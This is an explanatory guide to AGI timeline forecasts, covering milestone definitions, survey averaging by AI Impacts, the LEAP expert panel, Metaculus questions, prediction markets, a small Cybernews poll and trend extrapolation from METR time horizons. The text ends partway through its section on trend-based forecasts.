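# AGI timeline forecasts: who publishes them, how the public uses them and how to judge them

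## What an AGI timeline forecast says and who issues one

An AGI timeline forecast is a published date, range of dates or probability for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Survey researchers, forecasting institutes, think tanks, AI companies and online crowds all issue them, and most of the dates have moved earlier over the past five years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American think tank RAND, describes a shift from mid-century towards the near term in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power. The dates still lie decades apart, partly because forecasters use "AGI" to mean different events and partly because they really disagree. Sarma and colleagues point out that people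 with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast has an event, a date, a probability, any conditions it depends on, and a day of issue. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute on 2 June 2026, includes all five. The institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts). In its forecast, the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expects it by 2050.

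The forecast event is more than half of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page gives a shorter definition, in which the system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This requires more skill and sets no limit on cost, so the issuer's own summary describes a slightly different event.

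The panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. On the condition that AGI does arrive by then, it gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A reader who overlooks the condition will wrongly conclude that the panel gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even chance somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

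The date of issue matters because forecasts go out of date quickly. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On 8 May METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The preview's time horizon was already within the range that the panel's middle answers gave for the end of the year.

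The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October, is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction gives a year but no definition of AGI, and asks how anyone will score it a year later.

### The milestones, from least to most demanding

The automated coder is the milestone with the lowest bar. It comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the Berkeley non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The milestone is reached once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It covers only one occupation, and because it depends on the company's preference, it can be reached without any layoffs.

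The next term, AGI, covers a range of capability levels. At the lower end, Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The panel definition above, with its 90th-percentile professional, is stricter. The AI Futures Project's charts use a still stricter definition, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means the full range of human cognitive abilities and has proposed testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity.

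Some definitions are hard to place in the band. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions, one of them about robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from 80,000 Hours, finds this test too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too lax, because a model could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard than any of these work-based definitions. It is the milestone in a long-running survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work and excludes only tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. An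 older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a much lower standard, machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so readers have to check which definition of HLMI is being used.

The same survey's other milestone, full automation of labour, requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so Grace and colleagues reason that reaching HLMI should mean having reached full automation or being close to it. The researchers who answered placed full automation more than sixty years after HLMI, a gap that Grace and colleagues call surprising and cannot explain. Both questions carry the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so neither milestone requires economic deployment. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report says that full automation does require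 it, which would explain much of the gap. Language models drafted most of that report, with human checking, so the questionnaire is the safer source for a definition.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it does not fit on this ladder. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers have often interpreted this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour. Of the five terms, it requires the largest effect on the world, but it may require less capable AI than HLMI does, since a system that greatly sped up science could qualify without being able to wire a house.

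### Median, mode and percentile

Most forecasters assign probabilities to many possible arrival years, but a headline gives only one number from that forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 holds the following view (the figures are invented).

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 35% |
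| 2036–2040 | 15% | 50% |
| 2041–2045 | 12% | 62% |
| 2046–2050 | 10% | 72% |
| 2051–2055 | 8% | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | |

A percentile is the year by which the running total reaches the given percentage. Here the 10th percentile is 2030 and the 80th is 2055. The 50th percentile, called the median year, is 2040, so the forecaster thinks it as likely as not that AGI will have arrived by then. The mode is the peak of the distribution, here the block from 2031 to 2035. If she had given a figure for every year, the year with the highest figure would be the modal year. She can therefore say consistently that AGI is most likely to arrive in the early 2030s, that she gives it even odds of arriving by 2040, and that she sees a one in five chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2055. Her forecast has no average year because she gives some probability to AGI never arriving.

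AGI forecasts typically have a long tail of late dates because AGI cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. The AI Futures Project gives another reason for the skew in its own forecast. It expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, so the same uncertainty covers more calendar years. Older forecasts also had this shape. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy has a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile beyond 2100.

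### Capability, deployment and social change

Two forecasts can also differ because they concern different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three of them. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies and users build it into widely used products and working routines. Last, it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

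Suppose a company finishes a system in 2030 that can do most economically valuable work. The researcher's forecast is then correct. The company may keep the system internal for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Once other firms get access, they have to reorganise around it, and national employment figures change little until many of them have done so. If that takes fifteen years, the economist's forecast is also correct. The two forecasts contradict each other only if one assumes that adoption is fast.

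How soon capable AI would change jobs is an open question. Sarma and colleagues cite studies finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also give two reasons AI could move faster: software can spread quickly, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is evidence about the second stage, but it is weak evidence of how soon jobs will change.

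The milestones fall at different stages. HLMI and full automation of labour are at the first stage, because both concern feasibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, which puts it on the border of the second stage. Transformative AI is at the third by definition. The choice of milestone has practical effects. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

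### Who publishes forecasts

Publishers differ in whose forecasts they publish. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the HLMI survey, which began in 2016. The dates come from the researchers who respond, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to treat the dates as rough estimates. Metaculus likewise publishes the combined forecast of its users. The AI Futures Project instead attributes its dates to named individuals. It planned quarterly revisions, but the second of 2026 appeared late, in August, because staff were busy with another publication.

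A model's forecast may not be the view of the organization that publishes it. Epoch AI has published a model that turns trends in computing power into a distribution of dates. According to *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the model's default inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the considered view of Epoch's staff. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued its model-based reports under the names of the researchers who wrote them.

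Company leaders mostly give their AGI dates in conversation. Hassabis moved his to 2028 or 2029 in a magazine interview, according to Tom's Guide (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Official reports tend to relay other people's forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how much forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research, but does not settle the question.

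| Kind of publisher | What it publishes | Method | How often | Commits to a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey group: AI Impacts | Researchers' estimates for HLMI, full automation and single tasks | Questionnaire to authors at leading AI venues | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Yes, on behalf of respondents |
| Forecasting institute: Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public | Standing panel | Monthly, on changing topics | Yes, on behalf of the panel |
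| Measurement non-profit: METR | Time horizons of AI models | Tests on tasks with known human working times | As it tests new models | Mainly **measurements from which others derive dates** |
| Measurement and modelling non-profit: Epoch AI | Trend data, models, reviews of forecasts | Data collection and extrapolation | Data continually, models irregularly | Model outputs only; **others also derive dates from its data** |
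| Modelling non-profit: AI Futures Project | Dates for the automated coder and later milestones; scenarios | Model plus its authors' judgement | Quarterly by plan | Yes, by named authors |
| Funder with its own research: Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Long reports on transformative AI | Models of computing power, growth and research | Irregularly; the best-known date from 2020 to 2023 | Yes, by named authors |
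| Think tank: RAND | Reviews of forecasts and advice on planning | Synthesis of published work | Irregularly | No |
| Crowd platform: Metaculus | Running forecasts on questions with written resolution criteria | Aggregation of users' forecasts | Continuously | Yes, on behalf of users |
| AI companies | Leaders' remarks and essays | Personal judgement, with inside knowledge | Irregularly | Often, with varying definitions |
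| Official reports: *International AI Safety Report* | Summaries of evidence and expert disagreement | Expert synthesis | Yearly, with updates in between | No |

Many forecast dates draw on METR's charts, which report how long a task a given model can complete. The AI Futures Project combines those measurements with a growth rate and a judgement about how long a task an automated coder would need to be able to complete. The year it arrives at is its own forecast, not METR's. In April 2026 its forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because they had adopted a newer version of METR's measurements and a faster growth rate.

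University groups can be in the same position. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI models performed on text-based job tasks. It projects that, if recent trends persist, models will complete most such tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. This forecast is conditional and has a date, but it concerns text-based work at "minimally sufficient quality", which falls short of every definition of AGI above.

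## Reading a survey, an expert panel or a crowd forecast

A publisher that reports other people's forecasts has to turn many different answers into one date. Whom it asks, how it words the question and how it combines the answers can move that date by decades.

### How AI Impacts gets from answers to a date

AI Impacts sends its survey to every researcher it can reach who recently published at one of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

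Each respondent who gets the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats assigned at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent estimates how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, the respondent estimates the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

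AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and can have a long tail of late dates. The height of the curve in a given year is the chance, on that person's view, that HLMI will have arrived by then. The last step is to average the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability for year t, F₂(t) the second person's and so on up to n people, the published curve is

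F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

For example, one hypothetical respondent might give 2028, 2032 and 2045 as the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while another gives 2050, 2090 and 2200.

| Year | Respondent with median 2032 | Respondent with median 2090 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | under 10% | 25–30% |
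| 2045 | 90% | just under 10% | just under 50% |
| 2050 | just over 90% | 10% | just over 50% |
| 2090 | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 75% |
| 2200 | nearly 100% | 90% | about 95% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% between 2045 and 2050. The average of the two medians is 2061. Neither respondent believes that the late 2040s are the point of even odds: one is by then about 90% sure that HLMI has arrived, and the other gives it a chance of about 10%. The headline date marks the point where the early half of the sample is nearly certain and the late half has hardly begun to expect anything. (The gamma curves would not pass exactly through these points, which could shift the crossing by a few years.)

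Averaging the years directly would be worse. Suppose the second respondent had answered 2050, 2300 and 3000. The averaged curve would still cross 50% between 2045 and 2050, but the average of the medians would jump to 2166. Real respondents do give answers like this. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the mean time to a 50% chance of full automation of labour in the raw 2023 answers was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

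Adamczewski also examined the fitted curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot match three points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. The averaged result hardly changed, however, when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly.

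The format of the question matters far more. In 2023, two similar groups of people were asked about HLMI in different formats. The group that was given fixed probabilities and answered with years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while the group that was given fixed years and answered with probabilities reached it after 34. The raw answers, without any curves, show a similar gap. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave a 50% chance after 20 years, while the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave only 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the published estimate of 2047.

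The shaded band that AI Impacts prints around such a curve shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, not the range of opinion, and it gets narrower as more people answer. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Respondents seem unaware of how widely they disagree, since only 10% of those whom AI Impacts asked thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

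### The dates since 2016

The table gives the year in which the averaged curve reached 50% in each round.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI | over 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059 and later corrected it slightly.)

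The latest round appeared only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication, so the 2042 forecast reflects AI researchers' views in December 2024 rather than their current ones.

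Over eight years, the expected time until HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, with most of the drop between 2022 and 2023. Researchers really did change their minds in that year, which followed the launch of ChatGPT. The survey also expanded from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool made no notable difference to opinion. The question format didn't cause the shift either. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022.

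It is less clear what respondents changed their minds about. The survey also covers narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these appeared in both rounds. Their dates moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Some difference is natural, since most of the tasks were less than ten years away and their dates had little room to move. But the general dates moved so much more than the task dates that the shift looks more like a change of mood about AI as a whole than a set of revised judgements about what machines will be able to do.

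### Why the same researchers seem to give two dates

As defined, full automation of labour and HLMI should arrive at about the same time. The gap between their forecast dates has narrowed with each round since 2022, but it was still 56 years in the latest. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing among them. Some of these can be tested with their data and the raw answers.

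AI Impacts randomly assigned different people to the two questions, so a difference in who answered cannot explain a gap of decades. The averaging method cannot explain it either, because the gap is already in the raw answers, where the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. The gap also appears in the fixed-years format, where the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation a 10% chance within 50.

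Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those who answered about full automation may have been allowing for wars, collapses or bans. It is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap. To lower a 50% chance within 40 years to 10% within 50 by itself, the chance of a major disruption would have to be 80% or more in respondents' view. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it would be strange if the typical one were.

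The survey answers don't support another suggestion, that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" and of desk work when they read "tasks". If they did, they should have expected manual jobs to be automated last. But when AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by science with 77. Respondents also expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than the 22 years they gave for proving publishable theorems.

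The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be automated especially late. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone asked about "every task" without that preparation. Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption despite the instruction, as the RAND review did. AI Impacts could separate these effects by asking one random group the question on full automation without the job questions before it, and another group the HLMI question after them.

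Whatever the cause, an apparently minor change in presentation moves the answer by half a century or more. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, rather than say that experts disagree. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calls the predictions "extremely non-robust" and warns that people will pick the figure that suits their argument. That had already begun to happen. Among 20 academic works citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave the dates for both HLMI and full automation.

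Adamczewski instead treats the two questions as versions of one, pools the answers with equal weight, and takes the median probability in each year rather than the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so it would be a mistake to treat 2073 as the corrected version of 2047. His analysis does establish how widely the respondents disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance of automation below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. He advises publishing two points on the curve, never the 50% year alone, and a reader can likewise look for the 20% and 80% years before repeating the headline.

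### The people who did not answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. Low response is not unusual for a survey of this size. The AI Impacts FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which found that those with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a response rate of around 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a rate of 4%. Low response skews the forecasts only if the researchers who did not take part would have given different dates.

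AI Impacts takes sensible precautions against a skewed sample. It pays respondents, sends reminders and describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people cannot easily choose to take part because they are worried about AI. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey. Grace also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the forecast date forward a little.

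Another gap in the 2024 sample probably biases its forecasts in the same direction, toward later dates. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are likely to be under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their colleagues' public statements suggest that these researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do. However, Sarma and colleagues mention that people who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to work in it, which would make the forecasts of any sample of AI researchers too early.

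None of these comparisons covers researchers' opinions about AGI. Someone who thinks that AGI is a fantasy may well delete the invitation, even if they share a sex, country and employer with someone who responds. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for about a tenth of the non-respondents, though she doubts that the share is so high. The best-known complaint about bias, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, concerns the survey's figures on human extinction. Grace answers it by showing that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else. That is a good reply on extinction, but it doesn't show whether the survey is missing people who are sceptical about AGI dates.

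On balance, non-response is a smaller worry than wording. The known differences between groups would shift the forecast date by a few years at most, while changing the answer format shifts it by 17 years and asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts it by 56.

### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also includes members of the public for comparison. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025. Because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, it could see whether individuals had changed their minds. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, so it can only compare averages.

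The AGI forecast comes from the spring round. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

The experts' overall chance of about 40% by 2050 is 80% multiplied by 50%. This calculation is exact for one person's estimates but only approximate for a panel's medians, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. An example with three invented panellists shows the difference.

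| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Carla | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, as with the real panel, but the middle panellist here puts the overall chance at only 16%. This example is deliberately extreme. The error would be much smaller in a panel of hundreds whose members mostly hold similar combinations of views. The institute could remove this error by multiplying each person's two answers and publishing the median of the products. Until it does, "roughly 40% by 2050" is a fair summary, but "41%" is too precise.

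The experts' range of 2039 to 2065 is also easy to misread. It covers the middle half of the probability in a typical expert's own forecast, not the spread of forecasts across experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems. The median expert said 60%, but according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts said around 81% or higher and another quarter said 30% or lower.

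In the spring round, the median expert also gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. (The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.) The experts expect AGI two decades later, so they evidently believe that a machine will be able to do a day's programming long before it can do every office job. A reader who thinks that this programming ability will quickly lead to AGI has a reason to expect AGI earlier than the experts do.

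The panel also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will match or exceed the importance of agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. These figures are compatible, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians, and because a system could transform society without outperforming top professionals in every occupation. Still, they show that the AGI date is a poor guide to when these experts expect large effects.

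### Predictions about what panellists will say

Nobody can yet measure AGI directly, so the institute uses the panel's own judgment to settle the question. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution. It gives a definite answer even where the facts are open to interpretation, but it also means the forecast is about what the panel will conclude rather than about AGI itself. This caused problems for the institute with an earlier question.

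That question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 and asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this as if the experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected, including a blogger who writes as titotal. The institute then changed the text, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists "will say" that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

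The correction matters because the expected share equals the probability of the scenario only if the panel is sure to be unanimous. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 40% of the panel will call rapid and 60% moderate. Her correct answer is 40%, although she sees no chance that the majority will choose "rapid". Another expert, who thinks that everyone will agree in 2030 and that there is a 40% chance they will all say "rapid", should also answer 40%. The panel is unlikely to be unanimous, since its members disagree about so much else, so the 23% doesn't show how probable the experts think rapid progress is.

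The AGI question is sounder, because it asks for the chance that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but of a vote rather than of AGI itself. Panellists might be slow to concede that AGI has arrived, or might concede it early because the companies say so, and the forecast includes each expert's guess about such behaviour. The panel began in 2025 and probably won't still be voting in the 2060s, so much of the forecast may never be scored. "Experts see an 80% chance of AGI before 2100" is therefore less accurate than "Experts see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists".

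### Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Metaculus has two well-known questions on AGI, which it settles with tests rather than votes. The tests differ so much that a forecast date for one question cannot be used for the other. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns in at least 90% of a set of test sentences, score as well as the top quarter of candidates on the mathematics part of the SAT (the American college admission test), and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", one system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score highly on exam questions across many academic subjects, and solve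 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind employers use in job interviews.

One system has to meet all four conditions, so the forecast date is when the last one is met. If the crowd expects a machine to pass three of the tests in 2028 and to build the model car in 2033, the crowd's date for AGI is 2033. A late date can thus reflect doubts only about robot hands, or about whether anyone will bother to run the tests, since a company with a highly capable model has little reason to train it on a video game from 1984.

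Anyone can register and forecast, so the crowd is also self-selected and probably unusually interested in the subject. Users come and go and update when they like, so the median may move because the same people changed their minds or because people with other views joined. A panel such as LEAP can distinguish the two. But a Metaculus forecast can reflect a new model within days, whereas the AI Impacts survey was published almost two years after people answered it.

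In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays one dollar if AGI arrives by 2030 trades at 30 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a chance of about 30%. Prices are most useful for events in the near future. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar payable in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so even a contract on a certainty would trade at about that price unless the market paid interest on the stake. A trader who thinks a distant contract is underpriced may therefore still choose not to buy it. Long-dated prices so deserve less weight than short-dated ones, and a thinly traded contract deserves little weight at any date.

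### Checking a poll: the case of 103 researchers

Smaller polls appear often and usually come with less information. The news site Cybernews ran an online poll between 1 and 9 October 2026 of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Two thirds of the sample thought AGI was here or at most five years away. This looks like a dramatic change of opinion compared with a survey forecast of 2042 and a panel forecast of 2050.

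The poll is weak evidence about when its respondents expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it asked about AGI and set a far lower bar. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody had trained it. HLMI requires a machine to do every task, including physical work. Some respondents may have thought that the chatbots of 2026 already met the poll's definition of AGI. The same people would almost certainly have given later dates if asked about HLMI.

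Playtech does not say how many researchers Cybernews invited or how it found them. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of all AI researchers, the figure of 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. There is no sign that the sample was random, and the margin of error does not include the error a non-random sample can add. Playtech cautions that the poll does not represent a consensus of the scientific community.

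Respondents also chose from a list of periods and gave no probabilities. The 22.3% is the share of respondents who believe that AGI exists, not the probability that it does. Someone who ticked "three to five years" may have been almost sure or may have been picking the least unlikely option. Of the 103 respondents, 52.4% said that AGI still requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since two thirds said it was here or close, at least 19 people held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon or have read the two questions differently, but the overlap suggests that many respondents were unsure of their timelines.

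The same points can be checked for any poll, and most take a minute if the publisher has provided the information.

| What to look for | Why it matters | The Cybernews poll |
|---|---|---|
| The exact definition of the event | A lower bar gives earlier dates | Low bar: "a wide range" of intellectual tasks |
| Whom the pollster invited, and how many answered | The people who answer may differ from those who do not | 103 answers; invitations not reported |
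| The form of the answer | Years, probabilities and tick-boxes give different results | A choice of periods |
| How the pollster combined the answers | Means, medians and averaged curves can lie decades apart | Simple shares of respondents |
| Any condition attached | A conditional date overstates the overall chance | None reported |
| The spread of answers | One date can hide a divided group | Visible in the shares |
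| When people answered | Views on AI go out of date within months | 1–9 October 2026 |

The poll does well on the last two points. Its answers are nearly two years newer than those in the latest AI Impacts round, and researchers may have moved towards earlier dates since then. Measuring any shift would require asking a new sample from the same six venues the same question in the same words.

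## Reading a forecast built on a model or a trend

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They measure something, such as the length of task that AI models complete, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level would amount to the milestone. The forecast is the date when the trend reaches that level. Measurements can narrow down the starting value and the growth rate, but the milestone level is a judgement, because nobody has yet observed an AGI or an automated coder.

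### The biological anchors report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy made this kind of forecast influential. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She based her estimates on "biological anchors," which included the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, the computation it took to evolve that brain, and the size of the brain or the genome. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁵² operations, so she weighted each anchor and used the whole range.

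Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford, from falling hardware prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. The system becomes feasible in the year the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Suppose the system needs a million times as much computation as anyone can afford today, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every three years. A million is six factors of ten, so the wait is 18 years. Cotra's full range of requirements gave a median of 2052.

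Two years later she moved her own median to 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative and had become more confident that scaling existing methods would be enough. She still used the same model, so the 12-year change came from different inputs.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Most trend forecasts of 2026 start from METR's time horizons rather than from comparisons with the brain. Models succeed less often on software tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It uses the curve to estimate how long a task would take a person if the model had a 50% or 80% chance of completing it. The 80% horizon is always shorter. Neither horizon measures how long the model itself works, and it may finish in minutes a task that would take an engineer five hours.

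METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long horizons are so noisy because the collection has few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long a human would need for them. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks, which leaves few failures from which to estimate their limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

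The problem persists with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A plain extrapolation

Anyone can turn a time horizon into a date with one formula:

months to wait = months per doubling × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

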